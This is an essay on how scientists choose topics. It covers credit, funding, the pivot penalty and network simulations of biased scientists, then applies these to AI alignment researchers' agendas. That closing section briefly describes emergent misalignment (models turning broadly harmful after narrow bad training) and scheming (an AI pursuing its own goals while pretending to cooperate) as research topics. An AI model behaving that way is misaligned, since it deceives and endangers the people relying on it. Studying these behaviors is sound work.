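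*The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) compared prizewinners with similar scientists who did not win, and found that the winners were already more innovative before the prize and that the gap did not grow afterwards. If the winners had taken risks only to get the prize, we might expect them to become more cautious once they had it, although they may have wanted another. A stable gap fits better with lasting differences in skill, taste or collaborators, and the winners did differ from their peers in how closely they were tied to their collaborators.

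### What it takes to move a scientist

Money for a single topic is a better test than a general prize because it changes how rewarding that topic is relative to others. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers explains that the US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets aside about $2 to $3 million for projects on a narrow subject, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children. He collected data on the scientists who applied for this and other funding, and on what they published before and after. The American Council on Science and Health reports that he compared the words in applicants' earlier abstracts with the grant's stated aims to judge how far they would have to shift their research.

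Scientists did respond to funding, but Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that it takes a substantial amount to get them to work on even marginally different topics. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprinted the abstract of an earlier draft, which estimated that shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation, a small change in practice, takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits these figures, so they are only a rough guide. Myers (2020) adds that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them.

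The response shows that training does not completely determine scientists' choices. The price is harder to interpret. Kitcher's chemists lose nothing by changing methods, and he mentions retraining only as an obstacle to moving between fields. Real scientists may demand so much because they would have to learn new skills, because they like their current work, or because they expect less credit in the new area. Grants also pay for staff and equipment, so a scientist might accept one to keep a laboratory open without expecting more recognition.

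The fear of losing credit is reasonable. In a 2025 *Nature* study of tens of millions of papers and patents, Ryan Hill and colleagues found that work tends to have less impact the further it is from what its authors did before. They called this the pivot penalty. They measured the distance by comparing the journals that a scientist's new and earlier papers cite. The penalty appeared at every career stage and across fields, and it has grown over the decades.

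A scientist who stays with a familiar topic may therefore be protecting her future credit, so it is harder to treat staying as a sign of habit. Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* attributes the penalty partly to the difficulty of acquiring expertise, and partly to readers' trust in familiar names and the loss of professional networks. The penalty reflects skill if the work is worse, but reflects how a community gives credit if readers ignore equally good work by outsiders. The anonymous reviewer in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) suggested other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

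Applicants to doctoral programs are a useful comparison because they have little reputation to lose. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied all 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American public university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant wanted to change subject. Among applicants with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds, a change of average size lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, from a baseline of 15.0 percent. This effect is small, about the same as that of a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

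It is still evidence that lost reputation isn't the whole cause of the penalty. Applicants who change subject may lack the right training, or admissions committees may believe they lack it. A letter from a recommender who publishes in the new subject seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty, which suggests that the committees' doubts mattered. The letter's effect was statistically significant on two of the three measures of distance, but not on the main one.

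Among students who enrolled, an average change of subject was associated with a 10.7 percent lower rate of graduating at any given time. Xiang and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much students who changed subject published or how often others cited them. These students may have needed the extra time to acquire skills they lacked, after which their research was about as successful as other students'. But they had chosen to change subject and the university had admitted them, so the result may not apply to people who would change subject only under pressure.

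Knowledge and contacts are also linked to who changes topics later in a career. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) followed 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019. Those with more varied expertise and more varied collaborators changed their research topics more. This could be because variety makes changing topics easier, or because people who like change acquire both kinds of variety.

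Scientists also respond to dangers unrelated to recognition. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examined the years around the China Initiative, a US Department of Justice program against suspected economic espionage and foreign influence. The formal institutions of American science stayed the same, but some topics came to seem riskier, and scientists moved to new ones. An observer who saw only these moves might have thought the scientists were seeking credit.

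New tools can also redirect scientists. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study of 41 million papers by James Evans, who also co-wrote the research on chemicals, and colleagues. Scientists who wrote papers with the help of AI published over three times as many articles as those who did not and advanced faster in their careers, but the tools favored established fields over new ideas. Ambitious scientists would have a reason to move into those fields to use the tools, even if they had no attachment to the old questions.

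### Machine learning after 2012

In machine learning, one approach's prospects improved quickly. Researchers had discussed neural networks with many layers for decades, but most of the field regarded them as impractical. In 2012 one such network, AlexNet, made a breakthrough in recognizing images, and the approach, known as deep learning, came to dominate the field.

Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in the decade before the change. For each year up to 2022, they used a program to score, from 0 to 100, how closely each researcher's new conference papers resembled their earlier ones. They then compared these scores with how much each researcher published at the two conferences and how the papers ranked in citations.

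From 2013 on, a researcher whose score was ten points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year, but those papers ranked 1.77 percentile points lower in citations. This difference in citation rank was close to zero until 2015 and grew as deep learning spread. When Bao and colleagues compared 926 matched pairs of researchers, the more persistent member published about 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in citations was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that these researchers publish more is therefore stronger than the evidence that their papers are cited less.

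Researchers who had published the most moved the least toward deep learning, as did those in long-standing teams. This may reflect habit or pride, but it could also reflect a concern for credit, which comes from both papers and citations. A productive researcher who took up deep learning might have gained citations while publishing fewer papers, so someone whose employer counted papers had a good reason not to switch.

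Credit seekers in this field did not necessarily avoid popular topics either. Researchers who worked on fast-growing topics received more citations, presumably because a growing topic has more people to cite them, though topic growth accounted for only about a fifth of the citation penalty. Kitcher's chemists compete for one prize, so each additional competitor reduces the others' chances, whereas a citation to one paper does not use up the credit available to the next. Before concluding that peer pressure drew researchers to a popular approach, an observer has to find out whether the field rewards being first or being cited.

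Most researchers changed their work moderately, and Bao and colleagues give three possible reasons. These researchers may have wanted both papers and citations and settled for some of each. They may have wanted to move further but lacked the time, money or security. Or those who moved furthest may have had skills that suited deep learning, so others would have gained less by following them. The publication records fit all three explanations. The first is about credit, the third is about skill, and the second could involve either.

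Bao and colleagues suggest comparing people at career stages with different pressure to publish. If secure researchers move more readily than insecure ones with the same skills, career risk is probably what holds the others back. If both groups stay where they are, habit is a more likely explanation. There is slight evidence for career risk in geology, where earlier studies that they cite found that senior scientists accepted plate tectonics faster than their juniors. The senior geologists had less to fear from being wrong, but their broader experience may also have helped them see sooner that the theory was right.

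## Simulations of biased scientists

Publication records rarely show whether scientists stay with an approach out of habit or because they expect credit for it. Simulations avoid this problem because modelers can leave credit out. If some simulated scientists still pursue a better theory until their colleagues recognize that it is better, then bias can maintain research diversity without the incentive of credit.

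### How simulated scientists learn

The economists Bala and Goyal published the standard model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to science in 2007 and 2010. In the model, scientists choose between two methods, each with a fixed but unknown success rate. In every round, each scientist uses the method she thinks is better, counts her successes and reports them to her contacts. They all revise their estimates before the next round. Nobody uses the method she thinks is worse just to learn more about it, so once everyone has given up on a method, no new evidence about it appears.

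Zollman's example from real science is research on peptic ulcers. In the early twentieth century, doctors took seriously both the theory that stomach acid causes ulcers and the theory that bacteria do. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach tissue from over 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, because he used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial theory. Zollman does not think these researchers reasoned badly, since Palmer's study looked like strong evidence. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that they cause most ulcers.

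In the model, a scientist's opinion of a method consists of two numbers, written Beta(a, b). Here a is the number of successes and b the number of failures, and both include imaginary results that represent what she believed before she had any data. She expects the method to succeed at the rate a/(a + b). When results come in, she adds the successes to a and the failures to b.

Suppose two scientists use the same method, and one starts with a Beta(60, 40) prior for its success rate while the other starts with Beta(6, 4). Both expect it to succeed 60 percent of the time, but the first is as confident as if she had seen 100 trials, and the second as if he had seen 10. The method then succeeds in only 10 of 50 trials. The first scientist now has Beta(70, 80) and expects a rate of 0.467, while the second has Beta(16, 44) and expects 0.267. If both know that a rival method succeeds at a rate of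 0.4, the second scientist switches to it, while the first, who is more stubborn, stays with the original method.

Her stubbornness is useful if the method is better than it looked. Suppose its true success rate is 0.5 and the first 50 trials were extremely unlucky. The table shows what happens if she gets 25 successes in each further 50 trials and reports the results to her colleague.

| Shared results so far | Stubborn scientist expects | Flexible scientist expects |
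|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10 successes in 50 trials | 0.467 | 0.267 |
| 35 successes in 100 trials | 0.475 | 0.373 |
| 60 successes in 150 trials | 0.480 | 0.413 |

By the last row, the flexible scientist has returned to the better method. If both scientists had abandoned it after the first 50 trials, neither would have discovered the mistake. But if the method really succeeded only 20 percent of the time, the stubborn scientist would need about 100 trials to give it up, and the flexible one about 10.

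### Stubbornness, limited communication and transient diversity

The methods in Zollman's 2010 simulations are much harder to tell apart. One succeeds at a rate of 0.5 and the other at 0.499, and each scientist makes 1,000 trials per round. By chance, the success rate in a batch of 1,000 trials typically differs from the true rate by about 0.016, sixteen times the difference between the methods, so misleading batches are common. Distinguishing the methods with ordinary statistical confidence would take roughly two million trials of each.

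Zollman first gave his scientists weak initial beliefs, with a and b no higher than 4, and varied who saw whose results. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed faster than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbors' results, but they were more likely to choose the worse method. A misleading batch of results can turn a fully connected group against the better method at once, while in a ring some scientists don't hear of the batch and keep testing the better method.

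Zollman then let the scientists communicate but made them more stubborn by raising the highest possible values of a and b. Maximums up to 1,000 made little difference. At around 3,000, it hardly mattered who talked to whom. At still higher values, the order reversed, and groups with full communication did best while rings did worst. Stubborn scientists in a ring received too little information to change their minds, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. He stopped the simulations there and counted disagreement as failure, although some of these groups might have agreed later.

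He concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning a spread of effort that lasts long enough to test the rival theories and then gives way to agreement. Either stubbornness or limited communication can provide it, but together they make disagreement last too long. The case of the Greek doctor John Lykoudis shows that a stubborn scientist can rescue a theory only if other people see the results. Lykoudis treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958 on, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him.

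These simulations answer the question about ambition, at least in principle. Unlike Kitcher's prize seekers, Zollman's scientists never consider how many others are using a method. His model also includes the danger that scientists will disagree for too long, which can't arise in Kitcher's model because the chemists there find out at once when a method has succeeded.

### How hard the problem has to be

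Limited communication helps only in a narrow range of cases. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's 2007 simulations with different parameter values, running each setting at least 10,000 times. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the ring network's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method had a success rate of 0.51 instead of 0.501, and disappeared at 0.525. This makes sense because a difference ten times as large takes only about a hundredth as much data to detect.

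The advantage also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, groups with full communication agreed on the better method in 99.12 percent of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. Rings agreed on it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

The narrow range covers small groups with little data and two methods that are almost equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to recommend that scientists share less just when good data are scarce. They think better remedies would be stubborn scientists, scientists who sometimes test the method they think is worse, or stricter standards for how much data it takes to settle a question. All of these keep both methods under test while letting everyone see all the results.

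This finding limits what anyone can infer about a real field. Nobody can measure the difference between two theories' success rates during the dispute, and Rosenstock and colleagues say we do not know which real communities resemble which simulations. Stubborn scientists probably do little to help a large field with clear experimental results, but they may help a small field with ambiguous results a good deal.

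### Scientists who ignore unwelcome results

Zollman's stubborn scientists are biased only at the start, and afterwards they take every result they see fully into account. The biases Solomon describes also affect how scientists treat new evidence, as they did at the Lamont observatory. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) simulate a bias of this kind in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, and name Solomon among the philosophers who thought dogmatism could help science.

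Their scientists always accept their own results but sometimes ignore a batch that a colleague reports. The chance that a scientist accepts a batch is

p(accept) = λ^t

where λ is the probability that she would have given to exactly that result beforehand, and t is the strength of her bias. If t is 0, she accepts everything. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the batch with probability 0.56 when t is 0.25, 0.32 when t is 0.5, and 0.18 when t is 0.75.

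Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 groups at each setting, again with success rates only 0.001 apart. Within this range, groups with stronger bias agreed on the better method more often but took longer to do so. A group fails when everyone abandons the better method, and biased supporters of that method need more unfavorable evidence before they abandon it.

Some of this benefit may come from scientists taking in less evidence overall, as in Zollman's rings. A batch of 1,000 trials has 1,001 possible outcomes, so even the most likely one is improbable. A scientist who is sure that a method works half the time gives exactly 500 successes only about a 2.5 percent chance. When t is 0.25, she ignores that result 60 percent of the time, even though it is exactly what she expected, and ignores a surprising result of 460 successes about 82 percent of the time. But Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a version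 in which scientists consider only which method a batch supports, and accept the batch more readily the more they already favor that method. More bias again led to better choices, so the bias itself probably helps.

A stronger bias has the opposite effect. When scientists reject outright any result whose probability falls below a threshold, some groups split permanently into two camps, neither persuaded by the other's data. As the threshold rises, fewer groups agree on the better method, and eventually fewer individual scientists prefer it. The important difference is that under a mild bias every scientist still has some chance of accepting such a result. Heirtzler and Le Pichon resisted continental drift but later changed their minds, as mildly biased scientists in the simulations do, while Jeffreys never did.

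Yet geologists reached agreement without Jeffreys. The simulations count a group as agreeing only if every member agrees, so a single holdout can turn a success into a failure. Real communities can tolerate a few people who will never change their minds, as long as those people do not control the journals or the jobs.

### Peer pressure, distrust and unequal access to data

Some of the other influences on Solomon's list also have counterparts in simulations, and not all of them help a group learn. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor 2022) surveys this work. Conformity, the closest counterpart to peer pressure, generally makes a group learn worse, because people who would otherwise test a neglected method copy their neighbors instead. This fits Solomon's account of geology, in which peer pressure helped to end the disagreement but did not sustain it.

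Distrust among scientists can help or hinder a community's learning. If two groups each give somewhat less weight to the other's results, both keep their own views for longer and the whole community may learn more. French biologists' rivalry with the Americans may have had this kind of effect. But if scientists distrust whoever disagrees with them, they learn less, and the community can end up permanently divided. The two kinds of distrust would be hard to tell apart in a field where nearly everyone in one country holds the same theory.

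Solomon uses availability to explain why geologists with southern experience favored drift. In such cases, people have seen different evidence. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulate this with a simplified version of the dispute over phlogiston. The simulation has sixteen chemists, and the oxygen theory is right. Eight chemists observe how much gas a burning substance takes up, and eight observe how its weight changes. Each chemist has a separate degree of confidence in each theory.

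When the chemists told one another only what each theory predicts, the gas observers came to favor phlogiston and the weight observers came to favor oxygen. When they also shared how confident they were in each theory, both groups favored oxygen. So people who observe different things can support rival theories for a long time while still talking to one another. Both theories start out predicting the same uptake of gas, so the gas observers' preference must depend on finer details of how the model connects the quantities. It does not show that gas measurements favor phlogiston.

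If this is roughly what happened in geology, northern and southern geologists could have exchanged descriptions of rocks for years without agreeing. To agree, they would also have had to learn how strongly the other group's evidence supported drift as a whole. The conferences of the 1960s may have helped them learn this.

### Better answers that take longer

The same pattern appears in models that have little else in common. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, review six families of models from philosophy, biology and the study of organizations. They conclude that anything that keeps a group's solutions varied for longer improves the solution it finally settles on, but also delays it. Slow communication, copying errors, reluctance to adopt other people's ideas, and mild distrust of outsiders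 all have this effect.

How much delay is worthwhile depends on how the answer will be used. Ulcer patients in the 1950s needed a decent treatment soon, but they would also have gained much if a few more doctors had kept testing antibiotics. Delay does less harm when nobody has to act on a theory, as with most theories about the distant past. According to the review, the benefits also do not simply add up. Once one influence is keeping a group varied, free communication may be better than restricted communication, as it was among Zollman's most stubborn scientists.

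Experiments with people only partly support the principle. In a game in which teams combined ingredients to invent better medicines, over half of the partly connected teams overcame the main obstacle, but none of the teams whose members all saw one another's work did. But in a larger 2012 experiment, Mason and Watts found that fully connected groups did best even on complex problems, because their members still tried different solutions. A later study of a similar task suggested that this happens because people notice what their neighbors are doing and avoid repeating it. Simulated scientists usually can't do this, so simulations may exaggerate how much a real community needs bias to keep its members from all pursuing the same approach.

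Smaldino and colleagues also note that the models all assume that the problem is well defined, that everyone agrees on how good each solution is, and that everyone wants the same thing. The second assumption often fails when scientists compare rival theories. The chemists Kuhn described, for example, disagreed about which facts a theory most needed to explain.

### When apparent success misleads

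Solomon wants empirical influences on a community to be proportional to each theory's successes, which requires the community to recognize those successes reasonably well. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) examines what happens when it can't. Its simulated scientists collect data from an artificial world, build theories in the form of small neural networks, and copy parts of one another's theories. The scientists can check a theory only against data the community has chosen to collect, but Louis and Dubova can also check it against the artificial world itself.

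In 2,301 simulations, the scientists consistently overrated their theories. They overrated them more when they preferred to copy colleagues whose theories seemed successful, and the overrating grew as the world became more complicated. Communities with this preference discarded poor theories efficiently, but they explored fewer possibilities and missed better ones. *Better than Best* describes a related result, in which groups whose members choose at random among the better solutions they know of can outperform groups whose members always choose the best one.

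These results count against a community guided by empirical influences alone. They also suggest that ideology, loyalty and other non-empirical influences can be useful in another way, because someone who works on a theory for reasons unrelated to its apparent success may collect data that nobody else would. Solomon's standard allows for such people if their theory has had some success. But Louis and Dubova did not simulate ideology or loyalty to a theory, so the usefulness of these influences is an inference from their results.

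A community's search can also narrow when everyone consults the same adviser. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulate 100 researchers who each make twenty yes-or-no decisions about how to do their research. The value of one decision depends on several of the others, so a change that helps one researcher may hurt another. In each round, researchers copy a more successful colleague, try a change of their own, or ask an AI system, which can advise them on ten of the twenty decisions. In the simplest version, the system recommends to everyone the choices of the researcher currently doing best.

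Such uniform advice reduced the variety of the researchers' methods by 25 percent on average. Moderate use of the system still left the community with better methods than it would have found without AI when the ten decisions covered by the advice had little to do with the other ten. When the two sets were closely connected, the advice helped little at best, and heavy use made the community worse off. Researchers who could already explore many decisions themselves often gained early and lost later.

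Fazelpour and colleagues also tested two remedies. Advice drawn at random from the top tenth of researchers helped only when the two sets of decisions were largely separate. Advice tailored to each researcher's other choices helped much more widely, and moderate use of it preserved variety. But they assume that the system giving this tailored advice has every detail of a researcher's methods and can predict exactly what a change will do.

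The simulation's main contribution to the dispute between bias and credit is to show that a loss of diversity can be harmless or even useful if the problem separates into parts. It does not test either explanation, because the simulated researchers see at once how good any method is, so they can't hold biased beliefs about it, and they gain nothing from being first. Stubborn researchers might protect the community from uniform advice by resisting it, but they might also reject advice that would have helped.

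### Objections to relying on bias

Wu and O'Connor compare the ways simulated communities stay varied, and they advise against encouraging mild confirmation bias, even if it helps groups learn. Deep-seated habits of mind are hard to adjust, and nobody knows how to give scientists a mild confirmation bias without risking a strong one. Some real communities have split into lasting camps over matters of fact. Stubborn dissenters can also damage public trust in science, and companies can exploit the disagreement to delay action against their products.

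They have ethical objections too. In medicine, testing an inferior treatment for longer means giving it to more patients. Under a widely accepted rule of research ethics, doctors may enroll patients in a trial only if they are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, and a stubborn doctor is not. The scientists who keep working on a neglected theory are also worse off, since they will probably make fewer discoveries and get less credit.

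Wu and O'Connor object even more strongly to bias that leads a dominant group to ignore a marginalized group's results. In some simulations of this bias, the dominant group learns more slowly and so tests more possibilities. The marginalized group, which uses both groups' results, learns from those tests and is more often right. No one should want to preserve this arrangement, because it wrongs the people whose results are ignored, and they may get no credit for being right. Wu and O'Connor would rather have funders pay for work on less popular theories, which can keep a field varied without requiring anyone to reason badly.

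These objections are reasons not to promote bias, but they do not show that existing biases are useless. Wu and O'Connor accept that trying to rid scientists of confirmation bias could do harm, since mild bias may be keeping them from agreeing too quickly. Solomon, too, would rather redistribute biases than remove them.

### What the simulations leave out of Solomon's account

In the standard model, a scientist's starting beliefs and the results she accepts determine what she works on. One could represent ideology as a strong starting belief, so that a eugenicist begins with great confidence in Mendelism. Institutions are harder to represent. Columbia University and the plant breeders who funded Morgan's work paid for more people to study Mendelism, without having to change anybody's opinion, and those people produced more results in its favor year after year. The model leaves this out because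 everyone in it works on whichever method she thinks is better, whereas real scientists can pursue a theory they do not believe.

The models also come close to assuming Solomon's standard of fairness, under which non-empirical influences should favor each successful theory equally, rather than testing it. Zollman draws the starting beliefs about both methods from the same range, as do Gabriel and O'Connor, so bias favors neither method on average. In a group of ten, the chance that everybody starts out preferring the worse method is then only 1 in 1,024. If some lopsided influence instead gave each scientist a 90 percent chance of starting with the worse method, the chance that all ten do so would rise to about 35 percent. When all ten do, nobody tests the better method, and stubbornness only delays its discovery. The good results for biased scientists therefore apply to communities whose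 biases are fairly evenly spread, as Solomon thinks they were in evolutionary biology after Darwin, and offer little reassurance about a field like early genetics.

Finally, each method in the standard model has a single success rate, and one method is better, so agreement on that method is always the right outcome. The rival theories Solomon discusses usually have different successes, as in early genetics, so she might recommend the disagreement that Zollman counts as a failure. Comparing the two views would require simulating theories that succeed at different things, and then varying how evenly money, teaching and ideology favor them.

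## How alignment researchers choose their agendas

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, including future systems more capable than today's. They disagree about what the main danger is and how to prevent it, and they work on many agendas with different methods. Money, teaching and moral conviction favor some of these agendas much more than others.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes dozens of agendas and, for many of them, estimates the number of people working on each. Five of these agendas show the range.

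| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Correct the outputs of existing AI models, over and over, until they behave better | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out which parts of a neural network perform which computations | 100 to 200 |
| Sparse coding | Break a network's internal activity into components that people can recognize and name | 50 to 100 |
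| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how minds form concepts and how to translate between one mind's concepts and another's | 1 to 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two agents to be aligned | 3 |

These figures are rough, but no plausible correction would bring 3 anywhere near 500. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and acknowledges that it mostly found work that people can already write papers about, so it may have missed researchers who publish little. In a comment on the *Shallow review*, the company AE Studio complained that the entry on its research gave three of its papers invented titles. The count also depends on who qualifies as an alignment researcher. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts all of technical AI safety at about 600 people, so the figure of over 500 for iterative alignment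 probably includes many company engineers whom others would not count.

### What draws people to an agenda

The evidence about alignment researchers' motives is mostly anecdotal, but there is a good deal of evidence about how they enter the field. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined the career advising, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions that hold the community together. The typical recruit they describe is a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the community's forums and decides to spend her career on the risks of AI. Many recruits share the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Moral conviction and a sense of belonging are non-empirical vectors in Solomon's classification. They explain why people join the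 field better than they explain why a researcher chooses experiments over proofs.

Forecasts may have more influence on which agendas people choose. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to start on a mathematical theory that could take twenty. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a feature based on interviews, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says someone with such short forecasts might not even want to stop to write papers. A forecast isn't evidence that an agenda's ideas are correct, so Solomon would presumably class it as non-empirical, but it can still be a very good reason for choosing what to pursue.

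Newcomers also depend on whoever is available to teach them. MATS, a program that pairs beginners with experienced mentors, received about twenty times as many applications in 2025 as three years earlier. Beginners usually start with their mentor's methods, so the choice of mentors partly determines which agendas grow. Personal connections also affect who joins a team. Alex Altair, who had recently picked people for a new research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

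Several people have blamed funders and company leaders for the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute, which includes work on reverse engineering and sparse coding. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes its popularity to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers." He is not neutral, since he thinks the work is misguided. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models at universities, wrote in 2024 that demand for advisors had pushed some academics into the subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." They were partly joking, but they were describing incentives they could see around them.

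Researchers have also chosen agendas because of evidence. Researchers found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it harmful in many other ways, such as giving dangerous advice or expressing extremist sympathies. Arb Research reports that this discovery, known as emergent misalignment, quickly led to much further work, and lists 17 items. The result is surprising and easy to demonstrate, so its salience probably helped attract researchers, as vivid data did among geologists in the 1960s. But anyone could also get a quick paper by extending such a surprising result, and an ambitious researcher would have joined in for that reason.

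Evidence is hard to separate from conviction in research on scheming, which is when an AI system pursues its own goals while pretending to cooperate. According to a critical paper quoted in Transformer, people who are worried about dangerous AI may read too much into a model's odd behavior, as did researchers who believed fifty years ago that they had taught language to apes. If the critics are right, researchers' conviction makes the data look more striking to them, which then strengthens their conviction. An observer could classify this influence as either an empirical or a non-empirical vector.

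Credit in this field usually comes as jobs, citations and online attention rather than as one prize for one discovery. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that interpretability suits academics because they can do it without the largest models and can publish the results. Companies can also remove the credit for a topic by blocking publication. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. He asked why anyone would put time into work that the company might not let them publish. His account covers only one company, but his reasoning is what we would expect from someone who cares about recognition.

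### Crowding, rewards and training

Researchers who seek credit have reason to avoid crowded topics, unless the available credit grows with the number of people working on them. Newcomers kept entering mechanistic interpretability when it was already popular, and language processing researchers complained that they were rediscovering existing methods. In a strict race for priority, a rediscovery earns no credit. But the same researchers also complained that the newcomers didn't engage with mainstream academic venues. If a newcomer's colleagues and future employers read different papers from the original discoverers, a rediscovery can still earn her a reputation. The crowding is therefore evidence against a single race for priority, but it is consistent with either peer pressure or a search for citations and jobs.

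Ignorance of what others are doing caused the crowding in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation, but it is a less likely explanation here. In 2024, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reported that researchers were impressively accurate at predicting how promising the community considered various research directions. Alignment researchers seem to know which agendas their colleagues favor, though they may not know how many people work on each.

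Funders have changed the rewards for alignment research several times. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for better ways of measuring what AI models can do, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. It also offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. The first call raised the reward for one kind of work, much as a prize for toy models alone would. The second raised rewards across all 21 areas at once, so it should have had less effect on how researchers divided among them, but it may have drawn people away from other agendas.

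To find out whether either call led anyone to change topics, we would need to know what the applicants worked on before and afterwards, as Myers did for medical researchers. Arb Research estimates that more than 100 people measure AI capabilities, but they may have been doing so before the funding was offered. Saphra and Wiegreffe's remark about advisors is the closest we have to direct evidence, since it concerns academics who took up a subject because students and funders wanted them to. It suggests that rewards lead some people to change topics, but doesn't show how many.

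In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders, the small networks that researchers train to do sparse coding, on practical tasks. The team gave them lower priority and later argued for "pragmatic" interpretability, which applies simpler tools directly to safety problems. Even so, Arb Research estimated that 50 to 100 people were working on sparse coding that year, and listed 44 pieces of work, far more than for most agendas. Some of those papers were probably under way before the results came out. Other researchers may have thought the method could be fixed, or may have been attached to tools they had spent years learning.

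The DeepMind team could reuse many of its skills when it moved to pragmatic interpretability. A theorist who wanted to move to sparse coding, or an experimenter who wanted to join the learning-theoretic agenda, would have much more to learn. We can't treat the small number of such moves as evidence of loyalty unless we compare people with similar skills.

The closure of one theoretical group gives a slightly better test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago, had about ten people working on agent foundations, the attempt to define mathematically what an agent is and what it would mean to align one. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* reports that this work ended in 2024. Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, who had both worked at MIRI, were still publishing on agent foundations in 2025. They kept to their subject after losing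 their institution's support, which looks more like conviction or training than a search for rewards. But publications show only the researchers who stayed in the field, and those researchers may have found other funding.

Managers may have limited influence over these choices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on." This is compatible with the account of OpenAI's publication review, since a company can discourage one topic without being able to make people enthusiastic about another. Both are single statements about one company.

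### Choosing work because it is neglected

Some alignment researchers say they work on something because too few other people do, and one more person will therefore make more difference. This reason is distinct from both bias and credit. AE Studio has about 15 people on an agenda it calls "Neglected Approaches", which looks for good ideas that others have overlooked and builds prototypes of them. AE Studio also gave neglect as a reason for surveying the field, calling the study of the field's own dynamics an "interestingly neglected research direction" in its *Survey for alignment researchers*.

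Kitcher's altruistic chemist reasons this way, and effective altruists do so on principle. They commonly judge a cause by how important it is, how much progress people can make on it, and how neglected it is.

People's stated motives are weak evidence here, because Kitcher's prize seekers also move to neglected methods. But according to his model, altruism and prize seeking should lead to different behavior, especially towards long shots. If the two methods' chances of success have ceilings of 0.8 and 0.1, altruists would put 40 of the 100 chemists on the long shot, and prize seekers would put only three on it.

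Researchers are divided between sparse coding and the learning-theoretic agenda in a ratio of about 97 to 3. In Kitcher's model, with the values used in the earlier examples, prize seekers would divide in roughly this way if they thought the larger agenda eight times as promising. Altruists would have to think it about 12,000 times as promising to leave only three people on the smaller one. Few researchers can be that sure in a field where so little is settled, so altruism looks at first like a poor explanation of this split.

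But the result depends heavily on how quickly each agenda responds to effort. The earlier examples set this speed, k, at 0.1. Alignment may be much harder, and if k is 0.01, the same division would be right for altruists who thought the larger agenda only about 2.6 times as promising, and for prize seekers who thought it about 1.5 times as promising. When every agenda still has far too few people, even altruists should mostly join the best one. We can't tell altruism from ambition by headcounts unless we know how much each additional researcher adds, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

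Researchers' own opinions fit less well with the idea that they choose agendas altruistically. In AE Studio's 2024 survey, alignment researchers generally did not believe that existing agendas covered the range of plausible approaches. If many of them chose work because others were neglecting it, some should have moved into the gaps they saw. But they may have lacked the skills or money, or known that approaches were missing without knowing which one to try.

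Neglect alone is a poor predictor of whether people think a subject deserves more work. *What is the alignment community thinking* reports polls that asked about s-risks, the risks of AI causing suffering on an enormous scale. Few people work on these risks, and respondents tended to disagree that the research was on track. Yet they also tended to disagree that additional work on s-risks would be more important than additional work on risks to human survival. This is consistent with altruism, since an altruist should also consider how important a problem is and whether anyone can make progress on it.

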